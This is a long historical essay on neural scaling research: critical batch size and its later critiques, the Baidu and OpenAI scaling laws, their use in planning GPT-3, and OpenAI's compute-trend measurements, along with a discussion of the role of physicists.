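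The general approach looks like physics too. The paper uses a crude model with one important quantity, accepts errors of a factor of ten, and tests the model on systems that have little in common. OpenAI concluded in its post that neural network training need not be "a mysterious art". But researchers without physics training use second-order expansions all the time, and the temperature came from earlier papers on the same kind of training. The paper also thanks Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, for "initial ideas". Physicists would have found every step in the paper familiar, but it is hard to find one that only a physicist could have taken.

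The work also depended on engineers. Fourteen members of the Dota team made the measurements on their own program by changing the batch size and learning rate in the existing system. Training with batches of over a million observations meant running tens of thousands of copies of the game at once, and as far as the team knew, nobody had used such large batches in reinforcement learning when its project began. Without the Dota results, the largest measured critical batch size would have been the language model's 100,000, and the puzzle would have been much less striking, because the gap between Dota and image recognition was a large part of it.

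### The method in 2025 and 2026

The critical batch size has become a standard idea among people who train large models, but the noise scale has a more mixed reputation as a way to estimate it. OpenAI used the noise scale in the following years, including for GPT-3. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), it still gave the ideal batch size for the language models of that time, which was about one to two million tokens (pieces of text) by the end of training.

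The main challenge came from Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), they objected that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. With Adam, the best learning rate grows roughly with the square root of the batch size. They also doubted that the simplified noise scale is valid when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

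Instead, Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. From a saved copy of a partly trained model, they started several branches with different batch sizes and trained each on two billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss returned to within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For two models, with one and seven billion parameters, this size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or nearly 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not clearly follow the same trend. They used their measurements to train the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice during training. The model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

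Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. The 2018 paper defined the critical batch size as the point at which training becomes half as efficient as it could be. The 2025 method looks for the largest batch that does no lasting damage, which can be much larger. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this point after the most extensive test so far, with 433 training runs on image classifiers, language models and image generators of up to a billion parameters. Like the 2018 paper, it found that the noise scale tended to be too high for classifiers and too low for image generators. The noise scale was also too low for language models, where the 2018 figures had roughly agreed, but the gap was far smaller than several orders of magnitude. Most of the gap for classifiers disappeared under the 2018 definition. *OpenGNS* also confirmed the temperature idea, since well-tuned runs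 with different batch sizes had matching noise scales, and models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. Aach and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be chance.

The noise scale therefore tracks changes in the useful batch size well during training but predicts its exact value poorly. Many researchers now get the value in another way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes its batch size from a formula fitted by other researchers, in which the critical size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text, and then subtracts a 20% safety margin. Large developers often raise the batch size by hand during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 went from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01, a Chinese model, went from 16 million to 128 million.

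The critical batch size shows when a larger batch still helps but not which learning rate to use with it, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) note in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. Their own runs needed a small correction to the square-root rule. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models that learn from rewards, a combination the 2018 experiments did not include. When they adjusted the learning rate, batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts gave nearly the same progress for the same number of training examples, and batches of 2,048 and 4,096 did worse. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more examples to reach the same score.

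## The scaling laws for language models, 2019 to January 2020

After predicting the useful batch size, Kaplan and McCandlish studied how to predict a language model's performance from its size, the amount of training text and the amount of compute. They published their results with eight colleagues at OpenAI in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A group at Baidu, Amodei's former employer, had measured some of these relationships two years earlier.

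### The Baidu measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, started from the common belief that more data and larger models give better results. They wanted to know by how much, since a company that can predict the gain can decide whether to buy more data.

They worked on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took one or more of the best models of the time and made subsets of the training data, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds of times bigger than the smallest. For every subset they searched for the model size that did best on examples not used in training. The project used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

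When they plotted error against data on logarithmic axes, every field gave a straight line over a wide range:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |

Theorists, some using statistical mechanics, had also predicted power laws, but mostly with exponents of −0.5 or −1. With an exponent of −0.5, ten times the data would cut the error by 68%. In real systems, error fell much more slowly as data increased, and it fell slowest in language models.

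Better network designs lowered the line without changing its slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same slope, so a better design seemed to give a one-time gain without changing the return on extra data. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, but more slowly. For most of the word models, it grew as roughly the 0.7 power of the amount of text.

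Hestness and colleagues credited Michele Banko and Eric Brill with an earlier curve of this kind, from 2001, when the pair used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words. They also credited Amodei's Deep Speech 2, whose error rate fell as a power law when its developers added data. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), three of the Baidu researchers used the curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a target accuracy.

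The Baidu group had mostly studied one input, data, and fitted the model to it. The OpenAI team also varied model size and training length, and looked for formulas that covered several inputs at once. They could then ask how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

### What the OpenAI team trained

The team mainly used Transformers, which had become the dominant kind of network in language modelling since 2017. To predict the next token, a Transformer computes a weight for each earlier token in the passage and uses the weights to combine information from all of them.

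The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team kept only links with a score of at least three, a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading. The dataset, WebText2, had 20.3 million documents and about 22.9 billion tokens. The team set aside 660 million tokens for testing, so the losses below measure how well a model predicted text it had not trained on.

The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Most trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the whole collection. At that length, training the largest model took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. In other runs the team cut the training text to as little as 22 million tokens or changed the batch size, passage length or network shape.

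They used the same learning rate schedule in almost all runs, with the step size rising for 3,000 steps and then declining smoothly to zero. They tried many other schedules on a small model and concluded that most of the differences between reasonable ones were noise. Two runs that differed only in their random starting numbers typically ended about 0.02 apart in loss.

The team's figures for model size all exclude the *embedding*, the table a Transformer uses to turn each possible token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this table has more parameters than the rest of a small model. A model with two layers and a width of 128 (the length of each list) has about 390,000 parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in the table. The team left the table out because models with different numbers of layers followed different curves when all the parameters were counted, but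 a single curve without it.

### Three power laws

The main results are three formulas, each of which applies when only one input is holding the model back:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076, with plenty of text and training to near convergence

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens of text)^0.095, with a large model

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050, with the best choice of model size

Here compute is in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. The large constants have no deep meaning, because they depend on how the developer cuts text into tokens. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls:

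| Input | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Text | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 1/0.050 = 20 doublings of compute, or 1,048,576 times as much.

An 11% fall in loss for ten times the compute is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the loss is a logarithm. A loss of 2.4 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 9%. Ten times the compute would bring the loss to 2.14 and the probability to about 12%. The team warned that nobody yet knew how such gains would translate into useful abilities, and that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

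The data law has less evidence behind it than the other two. It covers only a little over two factors of ten, against six for the size law and eight for the compute law, and the team measured it with a single model of about 700 million parameters. For the size law, they compared the power law with other curves, including a logarithm, and the power law fitted much better. They left out models with only one layer, which produced a lump in the data, and the very largest models, which had not finished converging. Including them changed the fit only slightly. The same models followed nearly the same slope on books, Wikipedia and other web text, though they had trained only on pages linked from Reddit.

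The compute law also depends on the batch-size work of 2018. Most runs used one fixed batch size, which suited some stages of training better than others. The unadjusted curve of loss against compute had an exponent of 0.057. The team used the 2018 formula to estimate how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, which gave an exponent of 0.050. They thought the adjusted curve was more reliable for predictions.

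### How much the shape of the network mattered

A developer can make a Transformer deeper (more layers) or wider (more numbers per layer), and can also change how each layer divides its work. The team tested these choices by varying one and adjusting the width where necessary to keep the parameter count about the same. The loss changed by only a few per cent. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers, which had the shape of GPT-2, OpenAI's leading language model of 2019. Only networks with fewer than two layers or extremely odd proportions had losses far from the curve.

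Even a 3% difference in loss matters in practice. By the team's laws, a developer would need nearly 50% more parameters, or about 80% more compute, to lower the loss by 3%, so choosing a better shape could save a lot of money on a large run. But shape had little effect compared with the enormous range of model sizes in the study, which justified leaving it out of the formulas.

The type of network mattered more. Henighan trained LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a fixed-size memory. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but worse on later ones, where there was more to remember. The team also tried Transformers that use the same parameters several times, which did slightly better than standard Transformers of the same size but slightly worse than those using the same amount of compute.

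### Combining size and data

The separate laws for size and data leave out the common case in which both are limited. A large model with little text starts to *overfit*, meaning that it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text. The team proposed one formula for all cases:

loss = [ (a / parameters)^0.74 + b / tokens ]^0.103

Their fit gave a = 6.4 × 10¹³ and b = 1.8 × 10¹³. If the text is unlimited, the second part vanishes and the formula reduces to the size law, since 0.74 × 0.103 is 0.076. If the model is unlimited, only the data law remains. (Its exponent here is 0.103, against 0.095 in the separate fit, which gives some idea of how well the measurements pin it down.) Putting in some sizes shows how the two limits work together:

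| Parameters | Loss with 229 million tokens | Loss with 22.9 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.27 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion | 3.21 | 2.37 |

With the smaller amount of text, a tenfold larger model gains almost nothing. With the larger amount it gains 0.4.

The team chose this formula for three reasons. It allows for the expectation that changing the vocabulary should multiply every loss by about the same factor. It turns into the separate laws at the extremes. It also makes the effect of limited text shrink in proportion to 1/tokens when there is a lot of text, as random error in a large sample usually does. The team had little confidence in this last argument without data to support it, and said that the good fit was the best reason to accept the formula. The formula failed only for the smallest set of text, about 20 million tokens, which the model had seen in full after 40 steps.

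Theoretical physicists routinely work this way. They start with a guess at the form of an answer, called an *ansatz*, and narrow it down by working out what must happen in extreme cases before comparing it with the data.

The formula implies that the text must grow as the 0.74 power of the model size to keep overfitting equally small, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, nearly all of WebText2. The Baidu group had found the reverse, that text should grow faster than the model. By Baidu's figures for word models, a model ten times larger would go with roughly 28 times as much text, compared with 5.5 times by OpenAI's rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues noted the conflict without explaining it. The two groups measured somewhat different things, because Baidu looked for the best model for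 each amount of text, while OpenAI looked for the least text that would avoid a penalty. Baidu had also switched off the usual protections against overfitting, and OpenAI had kept one on.

### How to spend a larger budget

A developer with ten times the compute could train the same model on ten times the text, or a model ten times larger on the same text, or something in between. To find the best split, the team fitted a formula for how the loss falls during training when text is unlimited:

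loss = (size term) + (steps term)

The size term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and it falls as the 0.077 power of the number of parameters. The steps term is the extra loss from stopping early, and it falls as the 0.76 power of the number of steps.

If the compute budget is fixed, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by 0.077%, but the run must then be 1% shorter, which raises the steps term by 0.76%. The two effects cancel when the steps term is about a tenth of the size term (0.077/0.76). When the steps term is smaller than that, the larger model reaches a lower loss. The best run therefore stops while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

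That proportion is the same for every budget, so as budgets grow both terms shrink in step with the total loss. To lower the loss by 1%, a developer needs:

- about 13% more parameters (1/0.077)
- about 1.3% more steps (1/0.76)
- a batch about 4.8% larger, because the useful batch size grows as the loss falls

Compute is the product of parameters, batch size and training steps, so it has to grow by about 19%. Parameters account for 13 of those 19 percentage points, or about 0.68 of the growth, and text (batch size times steps) accounts for the other 0.32. Model size should therefore rise as the 0.68 power of compute and text as the 0.32 power. These figures use rounded exponents, and the team's own calculation gave 0.71 for model size. The team also measured this exponent directly, by finding which model size gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute, and got 0.73, which leaves 0.27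 for text.

The compute in the table is the minimum under their fitted formulas, and a run at the critical batch size would use about twice as much.

| Minimum compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 billion | 130 billion | 0.6 |

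Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. As compute grows, nearly all of the increase goes into model size, and the model eventually has more parameters than training tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," the team wrote in their discussion. They also estimated that researchers who trained their models almost to convergence, as most did, could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times larger for far fewer steps.

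The advice on how much text to train on was the least secure part of the work, and later researchers found that it gives large models far too little. There were already some reasons to doubt it in 2020. The exponent for text is what remains after subtracting the exponent for model size, so a modest percentage error in the size exponent becomes a large one in the text exponent. The best size is also hard to locate, because a model anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute. Finally, the advice is about short training runs, which the team said might work better with larger learning rates that they hadn't tried.

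### Where the formulas collide

The OpenAI team found a contradiction in their own results. To avoid overfitting, the amount of training text has to grow as the 0.74 power of model size, which amounts to the 0.54 power of compute. In efficient training, the amount of text grows with an exponent only about half as large. If a developer kept scaling up this way, the model would eventually overfit even though it never saw the same text twice, and the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows.

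They calculated that the two laws meet at about 10,000 PF-days, with a model of a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens of text and a loss of 1.7. All of these numbers except the loss could be off by a factor of ten either way. They took this to mean that the laws must break down by that point, which would rule out, for example, halving a loss of 2.4 by brute force. More speculatively, they suggested that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is. It was also possible that one of the exponents was wrong.

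Kaplan et al. (2020) acknowledged that they had no theory of why the loss followed power laws in model size and compute, and that without one it was hard to say when the laws could be trusted. The laws still lack a full explanation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a long survey of deep learning theory, warns that a scaling law can summarise what happens without fully explaining its causes.

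### Who did what

The paper includes a note on what each of its ten authors contributed. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and contributed equally. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote a fast version of the Transformer. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford built the text datasets. Henighan ran the LSTM experiments, and Amodei gave guidance throughout.

Four of the ten authors were physicists: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei. They led the study and analysed its results, but the range of the data came largely from the engineering. The Baidu researchers had often run out of memory when training their largest models on their largest datasets, and some of their runs took six weeks. Their word models used at most 40% of a collection of about a billion words, while OpenAI's models trained on 16 billion words. Without that text, and code fast enough to get through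 it hundreds of times with models of many sizes, the team would have measured the trends over a much narrower range. Other researchers had designed the Transformer.

In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), a Y Combinator talk to young company founders, Kaplan said that he had been "asking the dumbest possible question", and that physicists are trained to do this. People in the 2010s kept saying that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. He said that he and his colleagues "got really lucky" to find such precise trends.

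The interviewer then suggested that Kaplan had noticed the trends because he was a physicist. Kaplan answered that the useful habit was to look for the largest trends and make them as exact as possible. He remembered hearing brilliant AI researchers say that learning "is converging exponentially", and asking them whether they were sure, since it might be a power law. The difference matters because a power law continues to give small gains with every tenfold increase in scale long after an exponential would have leveled off. He said one mathematical tool had been somewhat useful, an approximation for very large matrices that mathematicians also know, but that the work did not consist of applying quantum field theory, his old subject, to AI.

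Kaplan, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gave another reason in an older interview, Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023). He thought AI researchers had become nervous about ambitious claims because their field had promised too much in the 1960s and 1970s and then disappointed everyone, whereas a physicist could look at the trends "with fresh eyes". This seems fair, though any outsider would have the same advantage.

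He also compared the laws with thermodynamics, as he and his co-authors had done in 2020. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, the scaling laws relate loss to size, text and compute without tracking individual parameters. Physicists later explained the gas law through statistical mechanics, which works out the average behaviour of huge numbers of molecules. The OpenAI team hoped that someone would do the same for neural networks, and they were open about lacking such an explanation. The comparison comes at the end of the paper, and none of the calculations depend on it.

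### Whether it took physicists

The Baidu work goes against Kaplan's account in one respect, because Hestness and colleagues had already thought of the question he calls the dumbest possible. They began from the same popular belief about data, then measured the size of the effect. They also wanted exact slopes and wondered how to improve them. Kaplan told his audience that a better slope was the "holy grail" because a developer who had one would gain a growing advantage over rivals. The Baidu group had made much the same point in 2017 under the heading "Beating the Power-law".

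Greg Diamos, one of the paper's nine authors, told Nutanix, a software company, that his doctorate was in computer engineering. According to O'Reilly (2018), he led computer systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory and had earlier developed a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. There may have been a physicist among the other eight, but the paper reads like the work of engineers planning what to build and buy, and it includes a section of advice for chip designers.

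Diamos's own speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, goes too far the other way by crediting him with discovering scaling laws and writing the first paper on them two years before OpenAI. By his own group's account, the first paper on power laws for data was not his. Deep Speech 2, one of the forerunners the group named, had Amodei as its first author and Diamos among its many co-authors. Amodei therefore knew from his time at Baidu that error could fall along a straight line as data grew, and he was guiding Kaplan and McCandlish in 2019. He may well have passed the idea on to them, though none of the three has described it that way.

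The joint formula for size and data looks most like a physicist's work, but Jonathan Rosenfeld and three co-authors published a similar one at about the same time, in 2019. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), explains that they first listed the conditions any formula for the error should satisfy and then fitted one that depended on both size and data. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues acknowledged the resemblance and said that Rosenfeld's paper had appeared after they finished their own work.

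The split of the compute budget is harder to find in other work. The OpenAI team saw some parallels with a 2019 paper by Aran Komatsuzaki, who had also looked at how to allocate compute, but they produced a numerical rule that a developer could apply to the next model. To do so they needed the useful batch size at each level of loss, which McCandlish and Kaplan had learned to predict a year earlier. Baidu's engineers had no such formula, and they had asked a different question, which was what model would fit a given dataset. McCandlish and Kaplan were used to reducing a system to a few quantities, and this may have helped them see sooner that compute could be held fixed, although an engineer could have done the same algebra.

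## Using the scaling laws, 2020

The January 2020 formulas described how one kind of network learned from one kind of text. Later that year, OpenAI's researchers tested them on pictures, video and mathematics, and used them to plan GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The people around Amodei also did this work for safety reasons, because they wanted to know how soon very capable AI might arrive. An obvious objection is that learning to predict progress also teaches people how to speed it up.

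### Pictures, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the laws held for other material. An autoregressive model handles a sequence one item at a time and predicts each item from the ones before it. Text is already a sequence, and the team turned everything else into one so that a Transformer could learn it in the same way:

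- Images: about 100 million photographs from the web, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. Each pixel became three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a 32×32 image had 3,072 tokens. The team also compressed 64×64 images into 256 or 1,024 codes.
- Video: about 100 hours of short clips, in sequences of 16 frames with 256 codes per frame.
- Images with text: small pictures and their captions. Some models predicted the picture from the caption, and others did the reverse.
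- Mathematics: problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and probability that a program generated. Only the answers counted towards the loss.

For plain text they reused the results from January and from GPT-3.

A pure power law had been enough in January. The new data needed a constant as well:

loss = floor + (a / x)^k

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute. The team fitted a, k and the floor separately for each material. They called the floor the *irreducible loss* and the rest the *reducible loss*.

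The loss has a floor because some of what a model has to predict is random, like a coin toss. Information theorists call this unavoidable loss the *entropy* of the data. The reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a Transformer with unlimited size, data and compute would predict as well as anything can, an assumption nobody can check directly.

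The table gives the main fits. The floor is per token, and a larger exponent means a faster fall in the reducible loss.

| Material | Floor | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Growth of best model size with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none found | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
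| Compressed images, 256 codes | 3.99 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Compressed images, 1,024 codes | 3.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Images predicted from captions | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The exponents for size and compute vary a good deal between materials. Ten times the compute removes about 35% of the reducible loss for the smallest images, 21% for 32×32 images and only 10% for text. The last column hardly changes, which surprised the team. Its stability means that, for every material, a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model, as the January paper had advised for text.

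### How close a model can get to the floor

The 8×8 images gave the best test of the floor, because the models nearly reached it. The estimated floor was 602 per image, summed over all 192 tokens, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few units of that. The team also estimated the floor from experiments limited by data rather than compute, which gave 599. The agreement between these two estimates is better evidence for the floor than a good fit to either set of experiments alone.

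The formula also predicts the compute needed to get within one unit of the floor for a whole image. This is about 1,900 PF-days at 8×8 resolution, 17 billion at 16×16 and 3 × 10²⁶ at 32×32. The last two figures are far outside the range of the experiments and depend heavily on the exponent. Henighan and colleagues pointed out that practical uses don't require a perfect model of photographs.

The team tested whether larger models were still worth the money once the loss had nearly reached its floor. They took the 32×32 image models, replaced the last layer with a classifier, and trained them further to name the objects in ImageNet pictures. The classification error kept falling as a power law with model size, even above ten million parameters, where the original loss had almost stopped improving. Models that started from random parameters overfitted instead. The last small improvements in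 prediction therefore seem to carry some of the information a model needs to recognise objects.

The team used the captioned images to measure how much information a picture gives a model about its caption. For the best models, a picture gave about as much information as two or three words of text, though the pictures were only 32 pixels across.

### Where the formula fitted badly

The smallest models, with around 10,000 parameters, did worse than the formula predicted on video and on the larger images. The team guessed that networks this small could not keep track of sequences of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens. For text they could not find a floor, even with the GPT-3 results, presumably because language models were still far above it.

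Mathematics was the weakest case for the scaling laws. The team left out two kinds of probability problem on which larger models overfitted, because the losses on these would have dominated the average. The estimated floor on the loss was 0.28 from model size but 0.14 from compute. The curves for problems as difficult as the training set were distorted, perhaps because the program that generated the problems repeated easy ones so often that models memorised them. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than any they had trained on, so larger models were better at these only because they were better at the training problems.

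The agreement in the last column of the table is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the new models used the same learning-rate schedule, and the team skipped the batch-size correction the January team had made, because it would have required extra experiments for each type of data. A flaw in this shared method could have affected every row.

They also found that the January contradiction between the compute law and the data law recurs in images. The point where the two laws conflict is very uncertain, because a 5% change in the exponent for model size moves it a long way. The team suggested that the best balance between model size and data might change at larger scales, and noted that they had not yet trained models in the range where their rule calls for far less data than parameters. Later researchers changed the balance, starting in 2022.

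Henighan is the group's clearest example of an experimental physicist doing an experimentalist's job. He is listed first on the October paper, which notes that he, Kaplan and Mor Katz contributed equally. He ran the image and video experiments and maintained the code for all the experiments. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments, led the data analysis and wrote the paper, and Katz worked on captions. But the paper credits McCandlish and Kaplan, the two theorists, with leading the research, and Amodei with arguing for a broad study. This division of labour is familiar in physics, though it is also common in machine learning.

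### Planning GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) appeared in May 2020, between the two scaling papers. It describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which OpenAI called GPT-3. All four physicists from the January paper were among its 31 authors.

The January work most clearly influenced how the GPT-3 team used its compute. Citing the scaling laws, the team trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". It compared one of its models with RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters. The GPT-3 model was almost ten times larger but took about the same compute, roughly 50 PF-days, because it trained on much less text.

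The full GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,600 PF-days. For that much compute at the critical batch size, the January formulas put the optimum at roughly 300 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a smaller model than this on twice as much text. By the same formulas, the smaller size should have hurt performance only slightly, since a wide range of model sizes does nearly as well as the best one.

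Other findings from 2018 and January 2020 helped with the engineering. The January team had reported that the proportions of a Transformer matter little, so Brown and colleagues could choose the number and width of layers to suit the hardware, since they had to split each model across many graphics processors. They also measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to choose the batch size, which ranged from half a million tokens for the smallest models to 3.2 million for GPT-3.

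The scaling laws did not help Brown and colleagues choose the training text, because the laws account only for its quantity. Raw web pages were plentiful but often poor, so the team filtered them by their similarity to better collections, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and an expanded set of pages linked from Reddit. During training they sampled the better sources more often than their size alone would warrant. On average, they went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. They judged that better text was worth a little overfitting.

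The January scaling law predicted GPT-3's loss very well for a formula extrapolated so far. The experiments behind it had stopped at about 14 PF-days of compute, and GPT-3 used some 260 times more. At 3,600 PF-days, the January law gives a loss of about 1.76. A new fit that included the GPT-3 models gives 1.73, with an exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050. The two fits are not strictly comparable because the text had changed, but Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the power law.

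Henighan and colleagues wrote in October that the scaling laws had "partially motivated" GPT-3. Developers were already building larger models, and the largest Transformers had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in the two years before GPT-3. Some researchers thought that making models larger was reaching its limits, because doubling their size had recently improved scores by only 1.5% on a hard test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues disagreed, and GPT-3 scored 76% on this test without seeing any examples, eight points above the previous best.

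### What the laws could not predict

A formula for the loss does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do. Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to study *few-shot* learning, in which a user includes a few worked examples in the text and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. They thought this ability might plausibly improve as models grew and their loss fell, and they trained the eight models partly to test this.

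Many abilities, such as answering trivia questions, improved smoothly, but arithmetic did not. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem right less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The compute law predicts that the loss should fall by about 12% between the same two models. On one test of whether a statement follows from another, every model smaller than the full GPT-3 did no better than guessing. No model of any size could spell a word backwards.

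Part of the jump in arithmetic probably comes from the scoring, which requires the exact answer and can therefore make steady improvement look sudden. If a model's accuracy on each digit rose from 70% to 95%, its accuracy on three-digit answers would rise from about 34% to 86%.

Results in the October paper support this explanation. McCandlish studied how question-answering developed across the GPT-3 models. Henighan and colleagues report, for example, the probability each model gave to various answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question, larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. The loss on the right answer improved smoothly with model size. In a similar test, mid-sized models answered "George Washington" whether asked for the first or the second American president, and only larger ones distinguished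 the two questions.

OpenAI could therefore forecast GPT-3's loss before training it, but it had to train the model to learn what the model could do. For people worried about dangerous abilities, predicting what a model can do is more important than predicting its loss.

### Why safety researchers measured progress

The group had started measuring the growth of AI before it had any scaling laws. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which Amodei and Hernandez wrote with four colleagues, estimated the compute behind well-known AI systems. From 2012 to 2018 the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly a factor of ten each year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline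 AI results*.)

The team counted the operations in training where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the days they ran, assuming that the processors worked at about a third of full speed. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in 2012, came to 0.0054 PF-days by the first method and 0.0058 by the second. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure 300,000-fold growth. Their choice of systems is a weaker point, because they included only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail.

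OpenAI gave a safety reason for the exercise. It said the trend might not continue, but even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". In the same post, OpenAI noted that limits on how many chips could usefully share the work had held back large runs. McCandlish was studying that problem as a Fellow that year.

Others doubted how much the trend meant. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that it would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. A further objection, published by AI Impacts, was that fast-growing spending can produce only steady progress, as in drug discovery, so more compute need not mean dramatically more capable systems soon. Its author thanked Hernandez for comments on the draft.

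GPT-3 is relevant to Carey's point. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that held the compute record in 2017, used about 1,700 PF-days, or 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, although the 2018 trend implied several hundred times as much by mid-2020. A larger run may have gone unpublished, but the 2018 doubling time was evidently a poor guide to the next two years. The compute law for language models held up well over that period. It predicts how well a model will perform given the compute used to train it, whereas extending the 2018 trend meant guessing how much compute developers would use.

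### What Foresight was for

"AI and compute" was the first project Hernandez worked on at OpenAI. He later described the aims of the Foresight team to Koehler and colleagues. He thought people who said AI mattered enormously were talking about what it might do in the future, while their critics were talking about what it could do now, so they talked past each other. He thought measurements would give both sides something to argue about. He hoped they would inform politicians, researchers and people deciding whether to work on AI, and that governments would start to track some of the same things. Two of his OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Jack Clark, had already testified to committees of Congress on AI.

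Hernandez acknowledged that the compute work did not show whether compute mattered more than better algorithms or more data, so he next tried to measure progress in algorithms. He and Tom Brown found that by 2020, training a system to the same standard took at most a twenty-fifth of the compute it had needed in 2012. He also asked listeners to take seriously the view that AI progress was slow on the problems that matter most.

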